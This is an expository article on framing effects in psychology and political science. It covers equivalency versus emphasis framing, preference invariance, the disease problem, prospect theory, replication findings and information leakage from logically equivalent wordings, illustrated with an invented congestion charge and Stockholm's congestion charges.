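# Equivalency framing, emphasis framing and when reframing changes a conclusion

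## Frames, considerations and conclusions

Framing is choosing how to present an issue, including which words to use, which examples to give and which points to stress. A framing effect occurs when presenting the same issue differently changes people's view of it. Psychologists, political scientists, sociologists and communication researchers study these effects, often by giving two groups different versions of a message and comparing their answers.

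Much of the vocabulary of framing research exists to distinguish two situations in which voters first back a programme and then oppose it. In the first, somebody has only rephrased the description. This can look alarming, because it is hard to tell what the voters want and easy to suspect that whoever chooses the wording decides the outcome. In the second, a later speaker has raised something relevant that an earlier one left out, and a change of mind is what one would hope for.

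### What a frame is

For decades the word "frame" had no agreed meaning. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman compared seven definitions, which plainly describe different things. The sociologist Erving Goffman used "frame" for the basic elements from which people build their sense of a situation. Todd Gitlin used it for principles of selection and emphasis. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman meant a decision-maker's conception of the acts and outcomes she faces, while Shanto Iyengar meant small alterations in how someone states a problem. Druckman quotes a 1954 complaint about this, and *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (2022), a review of framing experiments, still describes the literature as fragmented.

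Druckman noticed that definitions of "frame" fall into two groups. Some describe a frame in communication, which consists of the words, images, phrases and style that a speaker uses. A politician who discusses a campaign mainly in terms of the economy is using an "economy frame". Others describe a frame in thought, which is whatever a person sees as relevant to understanding a situation. A voter who judges candidates by their economic positions has an economic frame in thought, whether or not any politician put it there.

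Researchers need different evidence for frames in communication and frames in thought. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, whose work Druckman cites, found that American opponents of affirmative action changed their argument over the years. They first asked whether African Americans had earned special rights, and later whether it was fair to sacrifice the rights of whites. This finding describes public speech and doesn't show how people who heard the new argument understood it. Druckman uses the term "framing effect" only when a frame in communication shapes a frame in thought.

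### From information to a conclusion

Suppose a city plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The charge would cut central traffic by 20%, and one in ten low-income commuters would pay $5 a day. The city and figures are invented so that the facts can stay constant while everything else changes.

Those two figures are information, meaning claims about what would happen that are true or false regardless of how anyone feels about them. A consideration is a fact or value that counts for or against a position. The 20% is a consideration in favour of the charge for someone who cares about clean air, and the 5 dollars is a consideration against it for someone who cares about the burden on the poor. The same information can count in both directions, since a shopkeeper in the centre might see fewer cars as a reason to oppose the charge.

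The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a theory of how people answer survey questions. Its first axiom, according to the summary at adambrown.info, *Zaller and Feldman a simple theory of the survey response*, is that on most issues most people hold considerations that could lead them to decide either way. In their theory, a respondent averages over the considerations that happen to be on her mind when the interviewer asks.

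The weight of a consideration is how much it counts in someone's overall judgment. A conclusion is the result of that judgment, which may be a position, a recommendation or a degree of confidence. "The city should adopt the charge" and "the city should probably adopt the charge, though it is close" are different conclusions, even though both favour adoption.

A simple calculation shows how changing only the weights of considerations can reverse a judgment. Suppose a resident scores the charge +3 for clean air and −4 for fairness, and her overall judgment is the weighted sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, where each v is a score and each w a weight. If clean air has a weight of 0.6 and fairness 0.4, the sum is 1.8 − 1.6 = +0.2, and she narrowly supports the charge. If the weights are swapped, the sum is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, and she opposes it, although she has learned nothing new and her scores are the same. People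 don't keep such numbers in their heads, but the calculation separates disagreement about the facts from disagreement about how much they matter, which people often confuse in ordinary argument.

### Preference invariance

Preference invariance is the requirement that a person's preferences not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions of the options she happens to hear.

Rational-choice theory, which models people as choosing consistently among their available options, needs this requirement because it assumes that people rank outcomes, not descriptions of outcomes. The economist Kenneth Arrow called the idea extensionality, a term from logic. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, Arrow (1981) wrote that a choice depends on the set of available options and not on how that set is described. He gave the example of a household whose income doubles along with every price.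 The household can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before, so economists confidently infer that it will buy the same basket. If the larger numbers alone could change the purchase, both that inference and a standard property of consumer demand would fail.

How basic the requirement is becomes clearer next to its neighbours. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, by their normative appeal:

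- Cancellation: circumstances in which two options turn out the same should not affect the choice between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.
- Dominance: an option that is better in one respect and at least as good in all others should win.
- Invariance: different representations of one choice should yield one preference.

Many theorists had given up cancellation when experiments contradicted it, and some had given up transitivity, and they still had a recognisable theory of rational choice. But everyone accepted invariance, mostly without writing it down. Anyone who models a gamble as a list of payoffs and their probabilities already assumes that two ways of writing the same list should be treated the same.

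Violating it can also leave people worse off, as an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together those choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The reverse pair, which only 3% chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. When the experimenters offered another group the same two pairs, already combined, every respondent picked the better one.

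Invariance is hard to reject as a requirement, yet people violate it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, called it "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible". Druckman adds that if most citizens prefer policy A under one wording and policy B under an equivalent one, an official who sincerely wants to follow public opinion has no consistent preference to follow.

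### Equivalency framing and emphasis framing

Preference invariance is what gives Druckman's main distinction its point. An equivalency framing effect, in his definition, occurs when different but logically equivalent words or phrases cause people to alter their preferences. An economic programme that results in 5% unemployment results in 95% employment. Someone who favours it under one description and opposes it under the other has violated invariance, and it is impossible to say whether she supports the programme. (The best-known case is a problem about a disease outbreak, in which the description counts either lives saved or lives lost.)

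Most research on equivalency framing contrasts a positive description with a negative one. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (2025), the communication scholar Britta Brugman also counts changes of scale, such as stating a cost per day rather than per year, or a rate per 100 people rather than per 10,000.

An emphasis framing effect occurs when a speaker stresses some of the potentially relevant considerations and listeners base their opinions on those. For example, one speaker might present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. These descriptions are not equivalent. A listener might support the rally after hearing about free speech and oppose it after hearing about safety. Druckman denies that this violates preference invariance, because the listener is now weighing a substantively different consideration. She may simply have decided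 that safety matters more. That decision could still be a poor one, or the result of manipulation, but it would not make her inconsistent.

Emphasis can also change the grounds of an opinion without changing the opinion. Druckman describes work by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders on white Americans' views of affirmative action. Respondents opposed the policy whether the researchers presented it as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination, so a poll that recorded only support and opposition would not have shown the effect of the framing. Their opposition rested largely on racial considerations, including prejudice, under the "undeserved advantage" frame, but under the "reverse discrimination" frame it rested on how far they felt the policy threatened their own interests.

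Equivalency framing is sometimes hard to distinguish from emphasis framing. Survey respondents favour more government help for "poor people" but oppose it for "people on welfare", and some researchers attribute this difference to wording alone. Druckman reasonably doubts this because many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups.

Question order can also change answers. In a classic survey, 36% of Americans agreed that the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters, compared with 73% among people who had just been asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. Although the wording was identical, Druckman puts the result closer to emphasis framing, because the earlier question brings to mind a norm of evenhandedness, which is itself a consideration. People who hear the same words may therefore be judging different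 things.

Brugman reports from an earlier review she conducted with Christian Burgers that about one in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments was an equivalence frame, and the rest were emphasis frames. Some scholars want less research on emphasis framing because they find its effects hard to distinguish from those of merely drawing attention to a topic. Others reply that politicians and journalists rarely just restate a number, so experiments that do only this miss much of political argument.

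### One congestion charge, several versions

Back in the invented city, an official can put the plan to residents in many ways.

| Version | What the official tells residents |
|---|---|
| Original | The charge would cut central traffic by 20%. It would cost one low-income commuter in ten 5 dollars a day. The city should adopt it. |
| New wording | With the charge, 80% of central traffic would stay. It would cost one low-income commuter in ten 5 dollars a day. The city should adopt it. |
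| New emphasis, clean air | This is about the air we breathe. A fifth of the traffic would be gone from the centre. |
| New emphasis, fairness | This is about who pays. One low-income commuter in ten would lose 5 dollars a day. |
| Another value, personal responsibility | Drivers who fill the streets at rush hour leave everyone else to put up with the delay. People should pay their own way. The city should adopt the charge. |
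| Opposite recommendation | The charge would cut central traffic by 20%. It would cost one low-income commuter in ten 5 dollars a day. The city should reject it. |

The debate over Stockholm's congestion charges was a real campaign of this kind. The city introduced the charges as a trial in 2006 and made them permanent in 2007, and traffic into and out of the inner city settled about 22% below its earlier level. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that planners and economists had long recommended such charges as an efficient use of road space but had persuaded hardly anyone. The idea gained political force in the 1990s, when environmentalists took it up as an environmental measure. Opponents raised freedom of movement, taxation and fairness to the poor. The two sides also disagreed over whether to call it an "environmental charge", "car tolls" or a "congestion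 tax".

Public opinion went from two-thirds against the charges to more than two-thirds in favour, and Eliasson thinks reframing helps to explain the change. His surveys offer some support, since people's beliefs about the effects of the charges changed much less than their attitudes did. But over the same years residents got used to paying, voted in a referendum and saw politicians set the revenue aside for a new motorway, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to framing. The fairness argument was also weaker in Stockholm than in the invented city, because several studies in Stockholm found no sign that the charges fell harder on the poor.

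In the table, the new wording is the easiest version to assess. If 20% of the traffic goes, 80% stays, and readers can work out either figure from the other. Small changes can break that equivalence. "Nine low-income commuters in ten would pay nothing" does not follow from the plan, though it sounds like the same sort of restatement, because the plan leaves open whether those nine would pay a smaller sum. "1,250 dollars a year" follows only for a commuter who pays on 250 days.

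The opposite recommendation repeats the original facts word for word but reverses the advice, so the official must be giving the 5 dollars more weight, or the traffic less, without saying so.

The remaining versions are harder to judge. The two that shift the emphasis contain no recommendation. Residents who hear only about the air and residents who hear only about the commuters will probably supply opposite recommendations, and each group will lack a fact that the other has. The appeal to personal responsibility keeps the original recommendation but changes the reason for it. That may be harmless, or it may matter a good deal once the city considers a discount for low-income drivers. Someone worried about fairness would ask for the discount at once, while someone convinced that people should pay their own way might well oppose it. At what point does the official's reframing become a different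 argument?

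## Equivalency framing, or the same facts in different words

Rewording is the simplest thing the official can do, and psychologists have studied it most closely with a problem about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States faced an unusual disease from Asia that was expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes and were told to treat the scientists' estimates as exact. The programmes' outcomes were described as lives saved to 152 students and as deaths to another 155.

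| | "Saved" version | "Die" version |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 400 people will die (22% chose this) |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

The two sure programmes are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die. The two gambles are also the same, and every option in the table has an expected toll of 400 deaths. Yet most students chose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

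Neither majority's choice is odd on its own. A person who prefers 200 certain survivors to a one-in-three chance of 600 is averse to risk, which Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, calls a taste and not an error. Preferring the gamble is also a taste. The problem for expected utility theory is that people's taste for risk seems to depend on whether the same outcomes are described as people who will be saved or people who will die.

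Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 50 in every 100 students would have chosen differently had they read the other version, because 72 minus 22 is 50. The true share could be as high as 94, since students who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out in the totals.

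### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. According to the theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which is an outcome they treat as neutral.

The value people place on a gain grows more slowly than the gain itself, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. The same goes for losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of equal size. This is called loss aversion, and it is why many people refuse a coin toss that could win or lose them the same sum.

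In the disease problem, the word "saved" invites readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain. The word "die" invites them to start from a world in which nobody has died and count each death as a loss. To see how this could reverse a choice, suppose that the value of a gain of x lives is x^0.88 and the value of a loss of x lives is −(x^0.88). (The exponent is an estimate that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992.) Leaving aside for the moment how people treat probabilities, the four options come out as follows:

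- Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106.
- A 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93.
- Losing 400 people for certain is worth about −195.
- A 2/3 chance of losing 600 is worth about −186.

The sure programme is better in the first comparison, and the gamble is less bad in the second. If the exponent were 1, every life would count the same however many others were at stake, and the options would tie under both wordings.

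In this calculation, the curve in the value function and the shift in the reference point together produce the reversal, without any need for loss aversion. Both options in the "die" version are losses, so doubling the weight of losses gives about −390 for the sure option and −371 for the gamble, and the gamble is still better by the same proportion.

The calculated margins are also small for such lopsided results. The calculation gives the direction of the majority preference in each version but not its size, and it doesn't account for the students who chose against the majority. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, complains that hardly anybody seems to care about these people, although they make up roughly a quarter of each group.

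According to the second part of prospect theory, people act as if they multiply each outcome's value by a "decision weight" instead of by its probability. They give low probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little, while a certain outcome keeps its full weight. In the disease problem, underweighting the gamble's probabilities should make certain survival look even better next to the gamble, and certain death even worse.

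Rewording can change choices through these weights without turning any gain into a loss. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game to 85 people. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offered a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same prospects with the probabilities already multiplied. Of these, 42% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman think players of the two-stage game ignored the first stage because it was the same whatever they chose, so the $30 felt certain when it wasn't.

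They also cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains.

### A rival explanation

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the framing effect without a curved value function. It holds that people seldom weigh the quantities, because they first reduce the options to a rough gist. In the "saved" version, the sure programme becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved, or nobody will". The possibility of saving nobody counts against the gamble. In the "die" version, the possibility that nobody dies counts in the gamble's favour.

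The two theories predict different results if an experimenter deletes part of the gamble. Suppose the "saved" version mentions the 1/3 chance of saving everyone but leaves out the 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Prospect theory gives an outcome of zero a value of zero, so the deletion should make no difference. According to fuzzy-trace theory, both options now have the same gist, so the framing effect should disappear.

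Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested this in 2010 with 558 people and four environmental problems, one of them about a disease threatening 12 species of fish. With the full descriptions, 30% chose the gamble under the positive wording and 61% under the negative. Without the zero outcomes, the figures were 52% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the zero outcomes kept and the others deleted, they were 23% and 78%. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 Chinese participants and confirmed the main findings. The findings also held in two further studies, one that varied the gamble's probabilities and one that made either the gamble or the sure option better on average.

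This is awkward for the calculation above. It predicts the right majority in the classic problem, but it treats "nobody" as a term worth nothing, and people evidently respond to it strongly. (Deleting a clause may also change what readers take the remaining ones to mean, and some researchers doubt that even the full wordings convey the same information.)

### Rewording without a gamble

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble. Attribute framing describes a single property of a thing positively or negatively, with no gamble involved. For instance, people judge ground beef more favorably when it is called 80% lean than when it is called 20% fat. Kühberger reports that most researchers explain this by people associating "lean" with good things and "fat" with bad ones. He also mentions recent evidence that the effect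 shrinks or vanishes once people have tried the product.

George Quattrone and Tversky showed in 1988 that a similar change in wording can affect political choices. They asked people to choose between two economic programmes, J and K, where K had higher employment but also higher inflation. In one version, 90% of the workforce would have jobs under J and 95% under K. In the other, 10% would be unemployed under J and 5% under K. The inflation figures were the same in both versions. The share of people choosing K was 46% when they read about employment and 64% when they read about unemployment.

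The likely reason is that 5 percentage points look bigger next to a small number. Going from 10% to 5% halves unemployment, while going from 90% to 95% raises employment by about an eighteenth. The value function used earlier also makes the first change larger, at about 3.5 (10^0.88 − 5^0.88) compared with about 2.6 (95^0.88 − 90^0.88). The same improvement therefore counts for more against the extra inflation when the table lists unemployment.

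This problem resembles attribute framing because only the label on one property changes, but Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, classify it as gain-loss framing in a riskless choice, meaning one with no uncertainty about the outcomes. Under either classification, it shows that a change of wording can shift preferences even when the choice involves no risk.

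Researchers also study goal framing, in which a message describes either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. These messages often aren't equivalent. Sahn and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which some people read that keeping a pollution rule would produce job gains, and others read that dismantling it would produce job losses. One of these claims could be true without the other.

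### How well the effects hold up

The disease problem has held up in replication, unlike a number of well-known findings in psychology. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, 36 teams ran it again. An entry in an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gives their combined effect as d = 0.60. d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Gaines notes that the Many Labs effect was distinctly smaller than the original, with a 99% confidence interval from 53% to 67% of its size. FORRT lists four successful replications of the 1981 paper, but two of them test other problems, including one about going to another shop to save money.

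Reviews of the literature agree that the effect is real but differ on its size. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 studies of risky choices and found a reliable effect of moderate average size. His later reanalysis with Alexander Steiger found that most changes to the task altered the size of the effect but did not eliminate it. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, covered 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and found effects of d = 0.437 for risky-choice framing and 0.260 for attribute framing. Their figure for goal framing was 0.444, which conflicts with the very small and mostly insignificant effects in the later meta-analyses that Kühberger cites. Because goal-framing studies define equivalence so loosely, it would be unwise to rely on either result.

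In September and October 2020, Gaines adapted the disease problem to the COVID-19 pandemic, asking 1,000 Americans to imagine running pandemic policy for their state. Lifting every restriction would lead to 600 deaths a week. One plan for a slower reopening would save 200 of those 600 people, and another had a one-in-three chance of saving them all. Other respondents read the same outcomes described as deaths, and a third group read both descriptions. The share choosing the sure plan differed by about 5 percentage points between the "saved" and "deaths" versions. This difference was not statistically significant.

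Gaines's data give little support to the idea that wording stops influencing people once the subject is serious. Among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19, 66% chose the sure plan in the "saved" version and 46% in the "deaths" version. This gap was larger than among everyone else, although the subgroup was too small for a firm result. Gaines also accidentally changed "200" to "200 of those 600" in the "saved" version, which makes the missing 400 easier to notice and may have affected the answers. But his results differed most from the original in the "deaths" version, which had no such change.

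Other pandemic replications mostly found the effect. Gaines compares his result with 11 estimates from six articles. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. Naming COVID-19 in the question instead of a generic disease made little difference. His study looks like an exception, and nobody has shown why.

### Moral judgments

The disease problem also interests philosophers, because deciding who lives is a moral choice as well as a gamble. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments need no supporting argument because the process that produces them is reliable. But if that process leads people to approve a programme under one description and reject it under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments must be wrong.

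In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) collected 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive with a negative description of a moral choice. In experiments that gave each participant only one description, the average effect was d = 0.50.

That figure is probably too high. Small studies in the collection tended to report large effects, and suspiciously many results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance, as one would expect if journals reject null results or researchers adjust their analyses until they get a significant result. McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a procedure that estimates how many studies with weak results are missing and adds hypothetical ones to replace them. Adding 93 of these reduced the effect to d = 0.22, which is small but still clearly above zero.

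The estimate of 0.22 may be too low for the disease problem itself, since the Many Labs teams obtained 0.60 when they pooled results from all their laboratories. It is hard to say whether 0.22 is too low for moral judgment in general, because more than 200 of the roughly 240 effect sizes from the one-description experiments came from the disease problem or a close variant. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about choices between certain and uncertain deaths, but much weaker evidence about lying, stealing or breaking a promise.

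### When people hear both versions

Almost all these experiments give people only one of the two descriptions. In politics, people rarely hear just one, because an opponent who dislikes the number 95 can always mention the 5. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), an experiment with 580 people, Druckman tested what happens when people hear both.

His participants worked through a set of problems like those above. People in the control group read one frame and answered alone. Those who read negative frames were more likely than those who read positive frames to make mostly "negative" choices, meaning the ones a negative frame usually encourages. Other participants read the problem in one wording and then in the opposite wording, called a counter-frame. This largely removed the gap between those who started with the negative frame and those who started with the positive one.

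Discussion also weakened the effect, more so in groups that mixed people who had read opposite frames than in groups whose members had all read the same one. Participants with more expertise were harder to sway.

A counter-frame adds no facts, since anyone who knows that 200 of 600 people will live can work out that 400 will die. Yet many of Druckman's participants seem to have stopped being swayed by the wording once they saw both versions. This challenges Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 comparison of framing effects to perceptual illusions, because two lines that look unequal still look unequal after one measures them.

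Seeing both versions may not remove the framing effect if people see them at different times. McDonald and colleagues also found a substantial effect in the minority of experiments in which the same person judged both descriptions during a session. Perhaps those participants didn't notice that they were answering the same question twice. Druckman's counter-frame put the second description next to the first, so participants had much less to remember.

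### Concern about a problem and support for a policy

Wording can change how people feel about a problem without changing what they think should be done about it. Sahn and colleagues found this in a January 2020 survey of 3,510 American adults. Each respondent read about access to hospitals, high-school graduation, the safety of drinking water or debris in fish. Some read only about the problem, while others also read about a policy to reduce it.

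The problem descriptions gave the same statistic in a positive or a negative form. For example, respondents learned either that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care or that 20% live too far away. They then answered four questions on seven-point scales. Across the four issues, the negative version raised anger by 0.67 points, worry by 0.47 and the perceived seriousness of the problem by 0.48. It raised the priority people wanted the government to give the problem by only 0.28, and most individual issues showed no clear effect on priority. Fish contamination was the main exception and produced by far the largest effects overall.

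The policy descriptions had no detectable effect. One proposal, costing $10 billion a year, was described either as raising the share of people living close enough to a hospital from 80% to 90% or as cutting the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. Respondents approved of it about equally either way, and were about equally willing to sign a petition or volunteer their time. The same was true of the other three issues. These respondents had also read the problem in the matching positive or negative form, so whatever extra alarm the negative statistic caused did not detectably increase support.

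Concern might go up while support stays the same because support depends on more than the statistic. Someone can be angry that 20% of people live too far from a hospital while knowing little else, but to back a particular remedy, they have to believe that it will work, that it is worth $10 billion a year and that the federal government should run it. In the terms used for the congestion charge, concern is one consideration among several, so a moderate increase in it will change the conclusion only for people who were already close to changing their minds.

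Sahn and colleagues similarly suggest that questions about government may bring in new thoughts that compete with the first reaction, make people deliberate more, or make them rely on loyalties they already had. Their data slightly support the last explanation, since party identification was more closely related to the priority people gave a problem than to how angry or worried they were. They also describe an earlier experiment in which students read either how many college athletes failed to graduate or how many succeeded. Students who read about the failures judged racial gaps in graduation more serious, but the two groups held the same opinions about remedies.

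The null result has limits. The policy text was long, and the crucial numbers came at the end, when some respondents may have stopped paying attention. The researchers tested only splits of about 80 to 20, and they didn't ask the policy group how worried or angry they were, so nobody knows how much extra concern there was to carry over. Shorter and more abstract questions can produce a different result, as Quattrone and Tversky's did. Their respondents saw only two numbers for each programme, and the experimenters reworded one of them.

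## Whether equivalent wordings carry the same information

Many psychologists and economists treat the experiments on equivalency framing as proof that people choose irrationally. Their argument has three steps:

1. The two wordings describe the same outcomes.
2. Wordings that describe the same outcomes give a listener the same reasons.
3. If a listener's reasons are the same and her choice is different, she has no good reason for the difference.

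This argument looks convincing, and for decades most psychologists didn't challenge it. Each step has since met a serious objection, and the implications depend on which objection succeeds. If readers of the disease problem take "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" to mean different things, the experiment didn't test preference invariance. If they take the two phrases to mean the same thing but learn something from the speaker's choice of words, logical equivalence was the wrong standard for judging their responses.

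### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel thinks many readers of the disease problem don't read its numbers as exact. In ordinary English a number often sets a minimum, so someone who says she has 200 dollars for the rent isn't lying if she has 250. Read this way, "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will survive. "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, so at most 200 will survive. The gamble doesn't change in the same way, because it accounts for all 600 people in both versions. A reader who takes the sure programme in one version and gambles in the other may be responding sensibly to two different choices.

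Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the sure programme. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a Data Colada blog post by the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, summarises his results and reports an attempt to repeat them. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure programme in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16.

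Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, and the halving of the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.293). A rough calculation from his percentages puts the true reduction between −15 and 47 points, so "exactly" might have done nothing or removed the whole effect.

Joe and Leif showed the same scenario to online workers, with about 98 in each group, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already been including "exactly" when he ran the problem in his classes. Across 250 students over two years, 63% of those who saw the "saved" version chose the sure programme, compared with 25% of those who saw the "die" version. That gap is larger than the one Mandel found without "exactly".

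Mandel welcomed the replication but thought it left many points to answer, and he published a reply, *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference* (2013). In a further experiment, he compared participants by how they had understood the numbers. Those who read them as "at least" showed the usual framing effect, those who read them as exact did not, and a minority who read them as "at most" showed the reverse effect. This fits his theory well, but he didn't assign people to these readings, so whatever led some of them to read the numbers loosely may also have led them to follow the wording.

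A related objection is that the description of the sure programme is incomplete, since it mentions the 200 people who will be saved or the 400 who will die but never both, while the gamble's description covers everyone. When Kühberger completed the description in a 1995 experiment ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the framing effect disappeared. That result has not settled the question, since *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a replication and extension of a 2024 study by DeKay and Dou, reports that the effects remain under those conditions.

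Mandel is probably right about some readers. But the effect in Simonsohn's classes is too large for Mandel's explanation to cover most of it, unless students routinely ignore the word "exactly". The original instructions also told participants to treat the estimates as exact. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where it is hard to believe that anyone reads a sure gain as a minimum.

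### Half full and half empty

Even if both wordings mean the same thing and everyone knows it, a listener might learn more from one than from the other.

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. For example, a treatment has an 85% survival rate if and only if it has a 15% mortality rate. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a stricter standard called information equivalence. Two descriptions meet it when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker used. If she can, the choice of wording has "leaked" information.

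The stricter standard is needed because a speaker has to choose some wording to convey a fact, and the choice can itself be informative. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality* that anything that follows from "the cup is half empty" also follows from "the cup is half full". But a listener also learns which phrase the speaker chose. If people tend to use the two phrases in different circumstances, she can infer something about the circumstances from that choice.

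People use equivalent wordings differently, as Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 with a 4-ounce cup that had water up to the 2-ounce line. Speakers were more likely to call it half empty if it had started out full, and half full if it had started out empty. Other participants, who read only the description, were more likely to infer that the cup had been full when they read "half empty". The same thing happened with cups that were a quarter or three-quarters full.

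People seem to draw such inferences even when an experimenter hasn't set them a puzzle. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full cup and one empty cup and asked them, supposedly as a warm-up, to pour water from one into the other, which left both cups holding the same amount. They then asked half of the participants to put "a half-empty cup" in a certain place and the rest to put "a half-full cup" there. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to pick the cup that had been full than those who heard "half-full", and questionnaires afterwards suggested that participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

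It isn't only about cups, either. In another experiment, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had a single black side reported the number of black rolls. Only 36% did so if five of the sides were black. Three black rolls are a lot for a die with one black side, and speakers tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected. Sher and McKenzie call this expected or usual level the reference point. (It is close to the neutral outcome in prospect theory, but here it belongs to the speaker, and the listener has to infer it.)

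Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of a reasonable inference. Suppose that speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time about a glass that was full and 30% of the time about a glass that was empty. These numbers are invented. Before anyone speaks, the listener thinks the two histories equally likely. After hearing "half empty", her probability that the glass was full should be

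(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7.

A listener who hears a glass described as "half empty" learns something about its past. The logically equivalent "half full" would have shifted her estimate the other way. If speakers said "half empty" equally often whether the glass had started full or empty, the probability that it had started full would stay at 0.5, and she would have learned nothing.

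People usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half full" and "half empty" aren't equally informative. Suppose speakers say "half empty" about 40% of glasses that had been full and 10% of glasses that had been empty, and "half full" about the rest. If the two starting points are equally likely, hearing "half empty" raises the probability that the glass had been full from 0.5 to 0.8. Hearing "half full" raises the probability that it had been empty only to 0.6 (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.6). McKenzie and Nelson's participants likewise drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full".

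Leaked information can justify a different choice only if it bears on the choice. Someone who is only thirsty can ignore it, since both cups contain two ounces, but a patient choosing between an old treatment and a new one has reason to consider how their survival rates compare. McKenzie and Nelson's participants were more likely to infer that the old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that half the patients on the new one survived than when they read that half died.

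### From inference to preference

Listeners could draw inferences from a speaker's wording without those inferences causing framing effects. A 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, comes closer to showing that they do. Participants read that a basketball player had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". One group rated how valuable he would be to a team, and rated him higher if they had read "made". A second group estimated a typical player's shooting percentage. They tended to give a lower figure after reading "made", which makes the player they read about look better by comparison.

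A third group read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so the wording favored neither frame. Each member also saw an estimate from someone in the second group, presented as background information about typical players. They rated the player higher when the estimate came from a person who had read "made", so the inference reproduced the framing effect without the difference in wording.

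In a second experiment, the wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball. They presumably already knew how well a typical player shoots, so they had less to learn from the word "made". The same people responded as strongly as everyone else to how a medical treatment was described, which suggests that they weren't just more careful readers.

These results support an alternative to the association theory from the previous section, which holds that "lean" just sounds nicer than "fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this alternative for ground beef, where "75% lean" suggests that beef is typically less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. Both explanations could be true. The basketball results show that such inferences are enough to produce an effect, but not how much of the ordinary effect they explain.

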